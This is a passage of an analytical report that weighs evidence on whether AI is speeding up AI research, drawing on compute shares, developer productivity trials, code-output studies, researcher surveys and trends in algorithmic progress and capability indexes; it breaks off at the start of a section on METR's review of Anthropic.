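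Safety measures changed OpenAI's compute figures abruptly in 2026. On 20 July the company temporarily shut down a service that it used for training, and compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply. On 7 August it restricted work on its Astra models because they might have had critical hacking abilities. Over the next week the number of chips used for Astra-class work fell by a further 59.2%, while the number used for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that Astra had occupied about a quarter of the chips OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers had mostly moved to other models, so an observer who saw only the Astra figures would have wrongly thought that research was collapsing.

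A large investment can let a company buy chips and hire researchers in the same quarter, and a failed funding round can stop both. Investors who want revenue may also press a company to use more of its chips to serve customers, which would lower the share for internal agents however useful those agents were.

### Reading compute and hiring together

Compute and hiring are each ambiguous on their own but much more informative together. Every row of the table except the last applies to a company whose total compute is growing.

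| Compute | Research hiring | What it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Internal agents gain share from customers and experiments | Headcount holds or rises, and senior pay climbs | Research-first, before full automation |
| Internal agents gain share from customers and experiments | Headcount and pay both fall | Research-first, close to full automation |
| The agents' share levels off and experiments take most of the new chips | Headcount stagnates or falls, especially among programmers | Compute and experiments as the limit |
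| Customers take most of the new chips, and their agents grow as fast as internal ones | Research headcount holds while other industries shed staff | Wide economic use first |
| Total compute shrinks | Headcount shrinks | None of them, because money is short |

As an illustration with made-up probabilities, suppose that a fall in research headcount has a probability of 0.2 under both the research-first forecast and the compute view. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the fall alone favors neither. Now suppose that headcount falls and internal agents also start using more chips than experiments do. If this combination has a probability of 0.12 under the research-first forecast and 0.04 under the compute view, the ratio is 3, which would raise the research-first forecast from 50% to 75% if these were the only two possibilities. A company that overestimates its agents could produce the same pattern,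 so the pattern would be more convincing if it lasted for a year or more and appeared at several laboratories.

OpenAI may provide a test fairly soon, because its agent use can't keep doubling every month. In October at least a tenth of its researchers used $23,000 or more a day, and at least another 40% used $2,400 or more. The average was at least 0.1 × 23,000 + 0.4 × 2,400 = $3,260, or about $3.3 million a day for every thousand researchers at list prices. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $137 million a day, so agents for a thousand researchers would take at least 2.4% of it. If use kept doubling every month, it would reach the whole budget after five to six more doublings, around the spring of 2027. Growth in the budget would delay that date by a month or two, and so would the difference between list prices and OpenAI's own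 costs. A larger research staff or very heavy use by the top users would bring it closer.

Growth must therefore slow under every forecast, so a slowdown alone would not be evidence against automated research. The agents' share of compute when growth slows is more informative. If agents stop at 5% of OpenAI's compute while experiments keep expanding, the company has probably run out of research that more agents could speed up. If they reach 40%, OpenAI will have had to take chips from customers or experiments, and it probably wouldn't do that for long unless the agents were producing results.

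## Research output per researcher

A laboratory has good reason to give agents more chips only if its researchers then produce more. The output that is easiest to count comes early in the research process. A researcher or an agent writes code, someone checks it and merges it into the shared codebase, and the code is used to run an experiment. A few experiments improve a model, and only some of those improvements matter much. Most published figures cover the early steps, although the feedback claim is about the improvements that matter.

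A large gain at one step of research can produce only a small gain in useful results. Suppose AI lets a company write ten times as much code. Its reviewers can check only three times as much, its chips can run only 1.5 times as many experiments, and the added experiments test weaker ideas, so useful results rise by a fifth. As in Amdahl's law, the steps that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain. The company could truthfully announce that AI had multiplied its output by 10, 3, 1.5 or 1.2, but only the 1.2 is relevant to the feedback claim, because it measures useful results.

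### METR's trials of coding tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large open-source projects they had worked on for about five years. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for that task. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, they could not look more productive by writing longer code or splitting a task in two.

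The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. It increased their time by 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted it would save nearly 40%.

The slowdown result is now out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, more than half were new to the code editor that METR supplied, and they knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured matters more today, because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

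In August 2025 METR began a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. These are speed-ups of 1.22 and 1.04 times, but both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

METR doesn't trust these results, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to join the study. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand, and one said he avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Some participants ran several agents at once, so they could not say how long any one task had taken.

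A trial can miss most of the gain from AI if developers hold back the few tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 90% on the other three. All ten would take 26.4 hours with AI instead of 40, a speed-up of about 1.5 times. If the developer submits only the seven, the measured speed-up is about 1.1 times.

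METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. The refusals are some evidence that AI had become more useful, but they reflect developers' beliefs, and the developers in the first trial wrongly believed that AI had sped them up.

### Merged changes and finished software

Records from ordinary work avoid the problem of recruiting volunteers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average developer's pull requests rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase.

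Part of that rise may have had causes other than AI. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change in the same month among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. About 12% came when a developer first adopted AI, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods put the average effect at 1.14 and 1.18 times, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows over time.

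Once a company sets a target, its staff may meet it without doing more useful work. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas it would have shrunk if staff had split up their work to meet the target. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But they could not tell how much the added code accomplished.

The company's total pull requests tripled while its number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. The share of pull requests that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, and the share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo changes more often, which is reassuring for ordinary software. Research code is riskier because a bug can produce a false result without visibly breaking anything.

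Spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose 20-fold in nine months to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests rose 1.7-fold. The company did not limit AI spending and had many new projects, so He and colleagues consider their results an upper bound for the industry. In older code, the estimated gain from adopting AI was only 12% and could have been due to chance.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured several steps of the chain at once. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

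| Measure of output | Multiple after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to the human work needed at each later step. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between one step's output and the human effort in the next. If the two inputs are weighted equally, unlimited code would raise the next step's output by only 26% without more human effort.

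More new apps appeared in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. This is weaker evidence about AI research than it looks, because people have limited time for apps, whereas a better training method can be useful without customers. Each release may also contain more than it used to, and the data exclude internal software, which is most of what AI laboratories write. The decline from 17.3 to 2.5 is more relevant, because laboratories write, check and merge code in much the same way.

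### How much code AI writes

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. The AI-written share at Google is above 75%. People who write a fifth of the code would be five times as productive only if they still wrote as many lines by hand as before, every line were equally useful and writing code were their whole job.

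Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers might be less than twice as productive even when AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. The company in He and colleagues' study fits this guess fairly well. By the end of the study period, it had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written, yet output per developer had at most about doubled.

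The share of code written by AI doesn't cover deciding what to build, checking it or learning from the result. It is also a weak indicator of quality. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in a popular coding benchmark. The share of merged code is a better indicator of quality because a reviewer accepted the code, but acceptance means less when the reviewer is an AI. A share that has already reached 80% or 90% also can't rise much further, however much the models improve.

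Anthropic's count of lines of code has no upper limit. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If people had still written a fifth of that code, each would have been writing 1.6 times as much by hand as before. That is unlikely, so Claude probably wrote well over 80% of the code. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

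### What researchers report

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI at all, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives a median of 2 for Claude Opus 4.6 a month earlier. Todd finds the growth striking but doubts the figures themselves, because the poll was informal and overrepresented the heaviest users. He cites an estimate of about 1.6 by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Anthropic also expects the true March figure was somewhat below 4.

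It isn't clear what a fourfold productivity gain means. One straightforward reading, which Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers, is that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff lost all their AI but could each do four hours of work in every hour. Someone who bases their estimate on yesterday's programming task is answering a much narrower question.

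METR (2026) tried to separate gains in speed from gains in value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said AI made their tasks 3 times faster. Three different questions about how much more valuable their work had become gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times. One of these asked how many copies of the respondent, all working without AI, a team would have to hire as a replacement.

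AI can speed up a researcher's work much more than it increases the value of what she produces. In a 40-hour week, a researcher might spend 30 hours on her main experiments, where AI makes her 1.5 times as fast, and ten on charts and dashboards, where it makes her 20 times as fast. The same work would have taken 45 + 200 = 245 hours by hand, so she could accurately report a speed-up of about six times. But she would never have spent 200 hours on charts and dashboards. If an hour of making them by hand is worth a tenth as much as an hour of experiments, her output is worth 45 + 20 = 65 hours of experiments, about 1.6 times the 40 hours she worked.

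Anthropic describes work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but if nobody would have paid for four years of that work, counting it as four years of output exaggerates its value.

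Even a carefully worded question requires people to imagine working without AI, which some have not done for months. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. It could inspect public work for two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also be unrepresentative.

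Developers in the first trial believed they were 1.25 times as fast with AI but were 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of 1.5. A rough correction for the same error would reduce Anthropic's figure from 4 to 2.7 and the top of METR's range from 2 to 1.3. Nobody knows whether people still misjudge AI's effect on their speed by that much, or in that direction.

Having an AI estimate the time saved, instead of asking people, removes one bias, but the choice of tasks can still bias the result. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work in 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these as upper bounds on the real gain because people give agents the tasks that suit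 them, and the sessions exclude the rest of their work.

Companies also use surveys to argue that AI is doing little. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited a staff survey to support its view that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude automating R&D. In a review that May, METR objected that the survey provided little evidence about risk, criticising its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and noting that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence. A survey this weak can't establish a large speed-up or rule one out.

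### From eight times the code to uplift

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out researcher uplift from what Anthropic's staff do instead of what they say. Kwa (2026) starts from the eightfold rise in merged code and assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. He also assumes that AI helps with nothing else. With an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other research work, the calculation is

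researcher uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.8.

If the elasticity σ is different, researchers will change how they spend their time. Let g be how many times faster AI makes coding. Then, if they divide their time in the most productive way,

- researcher uplift U = [0.5 × g^(σ−1) + 0.5]^(1/(σ−1))
- increase in code = g^σ / U^(σ−1).

With σ = 2, for example, the uplift is (g + 1)/2. A g of 4.8 gives an uplift of 2.9 and an increase in code of 4.8² / 2.9, or about 8, which matches Anthropic's figure. Kwa solved the same equations for other values.

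| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.1 |

The uplift hardly changes because the two unknowns, how well code substitutes for other work and how much AI speeds up coding, offset each other. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have sped it up enormously for them to produce eight times as much code. A modest speed-up is enough if code is a good substitute, because researchers then spend more time on it. The estimates agree so closely partly by luck, because the increase happens to be near 7.4 (the square of the constant e). If merged code reached 30 times its old level, elasticities of substitution from 0.5 to 2 would give uplifts from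 3.5 to 8.5, and the method would be much less informative.

Kwa then allows for AI speeding up routine code more than important code, which lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7, with a central estimate of about 2.5. He thinks the uplift could be below 2 if AI writes much longer code for the same purpose, if much of the new code is barely useful, or if researchers write code partly because it has become fun. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Applying the middle of that range to Anthropic reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2.

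The assumption that coding took half the time matters just as much. If it took a third, the simple formula gives 8^(1/3), or 2. Kwa chose a half because most people he asked found it reasonable. Demirer and colleagues' results raise another difficulty. If their elasticity of 0.25 applied to Anthropic's researchers, AI would have to make coding about 270 times faster, and coding would take only 1.5% of their time. Either research at Anthropic has weaker bottlenecks than ordinary software development, or much of the extra code is worth less than the model assumes.

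Kwa's colleague Nate Rush accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one measure. Rush estimates that the real increase is closer to 2.5 times if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value. The simple formula would then give an uplift of 1.6. Anthropic could settle much of this disagreement by publishing how its researchers divide their time and how much of the new code they use.

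An uplift for researchers is also larger than the speed-up in research, because research depends on compute too. In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI was well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress. Kwa thinks this is consistent with a larger uplift for researchers. He uses a formula from Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, so an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55). Doubling the pace with no extra compute would take an uplift of 3.5.

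### A more convincing measure

The best measure of research output would be the number of improvements that survive into the training of the next model, weighted by the compute each one saves. A company would have to fix the counting rules in advance and assign AI tools to researchers at random. METR's follow-up suggests that few researchers would agree to work without AI, but they might accept a slightly older model. For two months, a company could give half of its teams the newest model and the other half the previous one, with the same amount of compute for each team's experiments. If three successive models each multiplied output by 1.3, their combined effect would be to multiply it by 1.3³, or about 2.2.

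Such a trial would be costly and noisy. A team may produce only one or two lasting improvements in two months, and good ideas spread between teams. The company would also have to withhold a tool it believes in. METR suggests cheaper steps, such as asking managers, instead of the staff who use the tools, how valuable the tools are, or asking people what they would give up to keep their AI for a month and then taking it away with a known probability. Independent researchers could also inspect a random sample of merged changes and judge which were worth making.

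### What each forecast expects

Kokotajlo's median forecast is a coding uplift of about 10 by December 2027. If coding was half of research and AI helped with nothing else, Kwa's simplest formula would give a researcher uplift of 3.2, and by Greenblatt's weights research would then be 1.9 times as fast on the same compute. A much larger speedup would require AI to help choose and interpret experiments. On a research-first trajectory, lasting improvements per researcher should therefore start to catch up with the growth in code during 2027.

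If compute and experiments are the limit, code per researcher should keep multiplying while improvements per researcher level off at any company that does not add chips. The field studies of 2026 look more like this, although the bottleneck they found was human work rather than compute.

If wide economic use comes first, output per worker should rise in other professions about as early as it does among AI researchers. METR's question about replacement copies would work equally well for accountants or lawyers. If they reported gains as large as the researchers' in 2027, and records of finished work showed the same, large gains at AI laboratories would be weak evidence that AI research skill will become superhuman first. For hacking, a comparable measure would be the number of serious, confirmed software flaws each security researcher finds.

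## The rate of algorithmic and capability progress

Higher output per researcher supports the feedback claim only if AI itself then improves faster. Estimates of algorithmic progress measure how quickly the compute needed for a given result falls, while capability indexes measure how quickly the best models improve for any reason, including larger training runs.

### What a doubled rate means

Suppose training a model to a fixed test score takes 900 units of compute today. If better methods cut the requirement to a third each year, the same score will take 300 units next year and 100 the year after, so efficiency triples each year. If progress became twice as fast, the requirement would fall to 100 units in one year instead of two. Efficiency would then grow ninefold a year, because doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain.

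The acceleration factor is therefore a ratio of logarithms. Going from threefold to ninefold a year gives log 9 / log 3 = 2, but going from threefold to sixfold gives only about 1.6.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, who compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range from 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. At that rate, training efficiency grows 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to three.

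In late 2025 Ho and a different group reached about six times a year by another route. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined many benchmarks into one capability score. Then they took three steps:

1. They looked at families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes, to see how much extra compute alone raises the score. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 on average.
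2. They subtracted the effect of extra compute from the improvement in leading models. The remainder, which they credited to better methods, was 0.297 a year.
3. They converted that remainder into the compute that would have bought the same improvement: e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times.

Small errors in the first step have large effects because its result goes into an exponent. The estimate is five times a year using the original LLaMA family, four using LLaMA 2 and 20 using LLaMA 3.1. The full range, from 1 (no progress) to 50, contains the whole range of the 2024 study, so the rise from three to six is not evidence of acceleration.

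*The Closing Window* (2026) reports that published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3 to 60 times a year. The high end comes from Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who estimated how quickly new models catch up with earlier ones. Catching up can seem to take less compute than it does. A small model may match an older one partly because its developers trained it on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, and the small model's training compute doesn't include the compute used for the stronger one. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason.

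Some apparent progress in methods may come from growth in compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small language models with and without important inventions of the past decade. The 2024 study implied a total gain of 22,000 times from 2012 to 2023, but at small scales Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100 times. They attribute most of the gain at large scales to the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and to a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. Both changes help more as training runs grow. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level.

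The measured rate of progress depends on which method is used as the baseline. Suppose a new method is 10 times as efficient as an old one on a given budget, and 20 times as efficient on a budget four times larger. If a company already uses the new method and quadruples its budget, its efficiency will appear to have doubled relative to the old method, even though it has discovered nothing and has made no progress relative to the new one.

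*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found no statistically significant change since late 2022 in how much scores on one knowledge test improve with extra compute. This is only weak evidence against Gundlach and colleagues, because the estimated changes were all positive but imprecise, and both of the large changes they identified came before that period.

The number of automated researchers that a given stock of chips can support depends on the compute needed to run a model, so this matters more for automated research than the compute needed to train one. *Efficiency vs Capability* therefore relies mainly on the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Adjusted for better hardware, these prices imply that the compute needed for a fixed score on hard science questions fell by a factor of 3.2 a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

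| Estimate | What takes less compute | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Training to a fixed performance | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training to a fixed capability score | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Scher | Catching up with an earlier model | About 60 times | |
| Gundlach and colleagues, without scale-dependent gains | Training at any scale | 1.1 times | |
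| Prices of open-weight models | Running a model at a fixed score | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 6.8 |

*Efficiency vs Capability* shows how much depends on this disagreement. It simulates a software loop on fixed chips 200,000 times, with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Progress accelerated without limit in 85% of the runs with the fastest fifth of efficiency gains and in none of those with the slowest fifth. Learning the true rate of efficiency gains would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for learning all five other inputs. Progress accelerated without limit in 49% of all runs, but this is not the probability of it happening in reality, because the model leaves out experiment compute.

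None of these estimates could quickly reveal a speed-up inside a laboratory. The 2024 study and Gundlach and colleagues cover the years up to 2023. Prices and catch-up rates reflect methods that have already spread to other companies. Ho and colleagues' 2025 method could include new models as they appear, but it requires figures for their training compute, and its margins of error are too wide. If progress became twice as fast, the estimate would rise from sixfold to 36-fold a year, which is still within the present range. A laboratory could get a much better answer by training models of several sizes with last year's recipe and this year's, then comparing the compute each recipe needs to reach the same scores.

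### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of AI history, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses Ho and colleagues' method to join many benchmarks into one scale. The method assumes that each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

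where a determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model three units above scores 95%.

A computer then finds the values of C, D and a that best reproduce the known scores. The 2025 study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model has to take every test. If one model takes an easy test and a medium one, and another takes the same medium test and a hard one, the medium test links both models and all three tests. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, making one point equal to one-twentieth of the difference between them.

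Epoch AI found that the top score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to each of four capability measures and tested how well each curve predicted later data. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures: the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. The best fit across those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

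Some curves that keep getting steeper also fit the data well, so the data could not rule out an acceleration that was still building. The fourth measure, an unusual set of coding tasks that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This may be because companies had not trained their models for such conditions. The measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

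Since the change in 2024, the index has risen at a steady pace. In data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI puts the slope for leading reasoning models at 14 points a year. Based on its scores, the record rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Researchers used coding agents far more in the second period than in the first, so the steady slope is some evidence against a strong feedback loop in models released by mid-2026. However, METR's analysis of Anthropic's internal index finds a recent speed-up at that company.

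The change in 2024 is also poor evidence for a loop. Matheus Popst pointed out in an Alignment Forum comment that it came at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help. Popst suggested that the change might be temporary, because laboratories were scaling up expensive new methods from a very low starting point.

### METR's study of discoveries

If AI is speeding up research, discoveries outside the laboratories should increase too. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, checks public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for changes around January 2026.

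The clearest change was in security flaws. The table shows how many flaws four software producers disclosed, with the 2026 counts converted to yearly rates. cURL is a tool for transferring data, and OpenSSL is encryption software.

| Software | Flaws in all of 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Yearly pace relative to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
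| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

Not all of these flaws were trivial. At cURL, the share rated low-severity fell from seven in nine to 22 in 36. But the number of flaws that attackers are known to have used rose by only 10% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to the security firm VulnCheck, while disclosures of all flaws rose by 45%. Attackers may take months to exploit a flaw, so the gap could narrow. People have also spent far more on the search, so the counts reflect money as well as skill. Anthropic alone is giving away up to $100 million of Mythos Preview usage for finding and fixing flaws.

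In mathematics, the number of new combinatorics papers on a large research archive roughly doubled from 377 in January to 743 in July, but a count of papers is a poor measure of their value. Lists of famous open problems are a better guide to value, though they are short. In 2026, people used AI to help resolve three problems from such lists, including the Jacobian conjecture. Solutions to the much longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős also appear to have accelerated. However, METR dated those solutions by the years of the papers cited, which the list's maintainer had warned against, and the same data has an unexplained rise in 2024.

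None of the seven algorithm series clearly sped up. Two of them track how fast neural networks can be trained. In the NanoGPT contest, AI had made five of the recorded contributions, accounting for a fairly small share of the total progress. An AI system also cut the record time for training an image classifier by about 23%, which was not unusually large by past standards. The other series covered file compression, chess software, matrix multiplication and two measures of progress on optimisation problems.

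At face value, METR's results count against the claim that AI research skill will become superhuman first, because AI accelerated the search for security flaws without visibly accelerating the work closest to AI research. But some of the algorithm series could hardly have shown a change. The data for one optimisation program ended with its 2025 release, and nobody had set a new compression record since October 2023. Secrecy is a larger problem, because software makers normally disclose flaws once they have fixed them, while AI companies have good reason to hide better training methods. Anthropic also limits how much public versions of Claude will help with developing frontier models, which may hold back outsiders in the speed contests. METR used AI agents to collect and analyse the data, and warns that mistakes probably remain.

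The few gains companies have announced are small compared with the normal pace of progress. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If efficiency grows threefold a year, that is about three days of progress. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol helped make text generation more than 15% more efficient, which is about six weeks of progress at the same rate. A feedback loop would need a steady supply of such gains on top of what researchers would have found anyway.

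### How these measurements can mislead

**The index has no natural unit**, so progress that is steady on one scale can accelerate steeply on another. Ho and colleagues found that their score rises by about 0.55 a year, and that time horizons multiply more than sevenfold for the same rise. The size of the 2024 acceleration also depends on the scale. Epoch AI put it at 90% on the index but only 40% on METR's time horizons. A steady rise on the index therefore doesn't show that AI's usefulness for research is growing at a steady rate.

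**Benchmarks saturate.** Under the index's formula, a model that improves from three to four units above a benchmark's difficulty raises its score only from 95% to 98%, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide. When nearly every model fails a new benchmark, the scores contain little information about how hard it is, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. The mix of tests also leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so a faster rise in the index may show only that companies have trained harder on those subjects.

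**As with time horizons, faster growth driven by a new training method, such as reinforcement learning, may not last.** If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a company's training compute and its share grows tenfold each year, it takes up the whole budget after two years and can then grow no faster than the budget.

**More compute can be mistaken for better methods.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. By Ho and colleagues' figures, this adds 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 to their score each year, nearly as much as the 0.297 from better methods. If training compute grew 25-fold a year instead, the score would rise about 1.5 times as fast with no change in the rate of algorithmic progress.

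**Public releases lag behind internal models.** A constant delay would shift the index without changing its slope, but a growing delay would make the slope shallower. If companies held models back for two months at the start of a year and five months at the end, the public would see only nine months of progress that year, which could hide all of a one-third speed-up inside the companies.

### Telling a jump from a loop

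A self-reinforcing loop would make progress keep speeding up. The table compares this pattern with two milder ones, all starting from an index of 170 in January 2027. In each, the index gains 14 points in the first half-year instead of the usual 7.

| Pattern | July 2027 | January 2028 | July 2028 | January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single jump, then the old pace | 184 | 191 | 198 | 205 |
| Lasting change to double the old pace | 184 | 198 | 212 | 226 |
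| Loop, with each half-year's gain 20% larger than the last | 184 | 201 | 221 | 245 |

After six months, the three patterns are identical. After a year, the lasting change is 7 points ahead of the single jump, and the loop is only 3 points ahead of the lasting change. The loop's lead over the lasting change reaches 9 points after 18 months. Individual models vary by several points, so even an acceleration this large would take about a year to distinguish from a single jump, and at least 18 months to distinguish from a lasting but constant change.

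This problem arose on a small scale in spring 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview looked unusually strong. Todd listed four possible explanations: chance, an exceptionally large training run, general skills that would keep improving quickly, and AI making researchers much more productive. He proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. The releases that followed were close to the trend on Epoch's index. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above it and Claude Fable 5 was 0.5 above, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were each about 2 points below.

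A faster automatic alarm is possible but unreliable. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, their method detected a doubling of the index's slope within two or three months with moderately noisy data. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6, which would raise a 10% probability of acceleration to about 23%.

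If algorithmic progress became twice as fast while compute grew as before, the index would rise only about 1.5 times as fast, or 21 points a year instead of 14, based on Ho and colleagues' figures. Epoch AI expects the next record model to score about 170 if it appears at the start of 2027, with a 90% range from 166 to 176. If that range keeps widening at its recent rate, models improving by 21 points a year would take nearly a year and a half to rise above it.

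A longer window also guards against mistaking one major invention for a feedback loop. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined a threefold acceleration as two years in which effective compute grows as much as it would have in six years at the old rate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the transformer was equivalent to nearly two years of algorithmic progress, so an invention of that size would not meet this definition on its own.

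On these numbers, if the index gains at least 21 points a year for 18 months without faster growth in training compute, a temporary jump is an unlikely explanation. A feedback loop would also require each half-year's gain to be larger than the last, through several generations of models. Directly measured compute efficiency should also improve faster, because a change in what companies train for could explain a rise in the index alone.

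A weak loop could fail this test. *Efficiency vs Capability* gives a central estimate of 1.07 for the return to efficiency research, its counterpart of Forethought's r. That is just above 1, the threshold above which the loop sustains itself. If efficiency were the only constraint, each doubling of all the research done so far would then speed up progress by only about 5%, and the index could look straight for years.

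## Whether AI is causing the speed-up, and what outsiders can check

On the public capability index, leading models have improved at a steady pace since 2024. But METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal records and concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably because of AI. This is unusually direct evidence for the feedback claim, but people outside the company can check very little of it.

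### What METR saw

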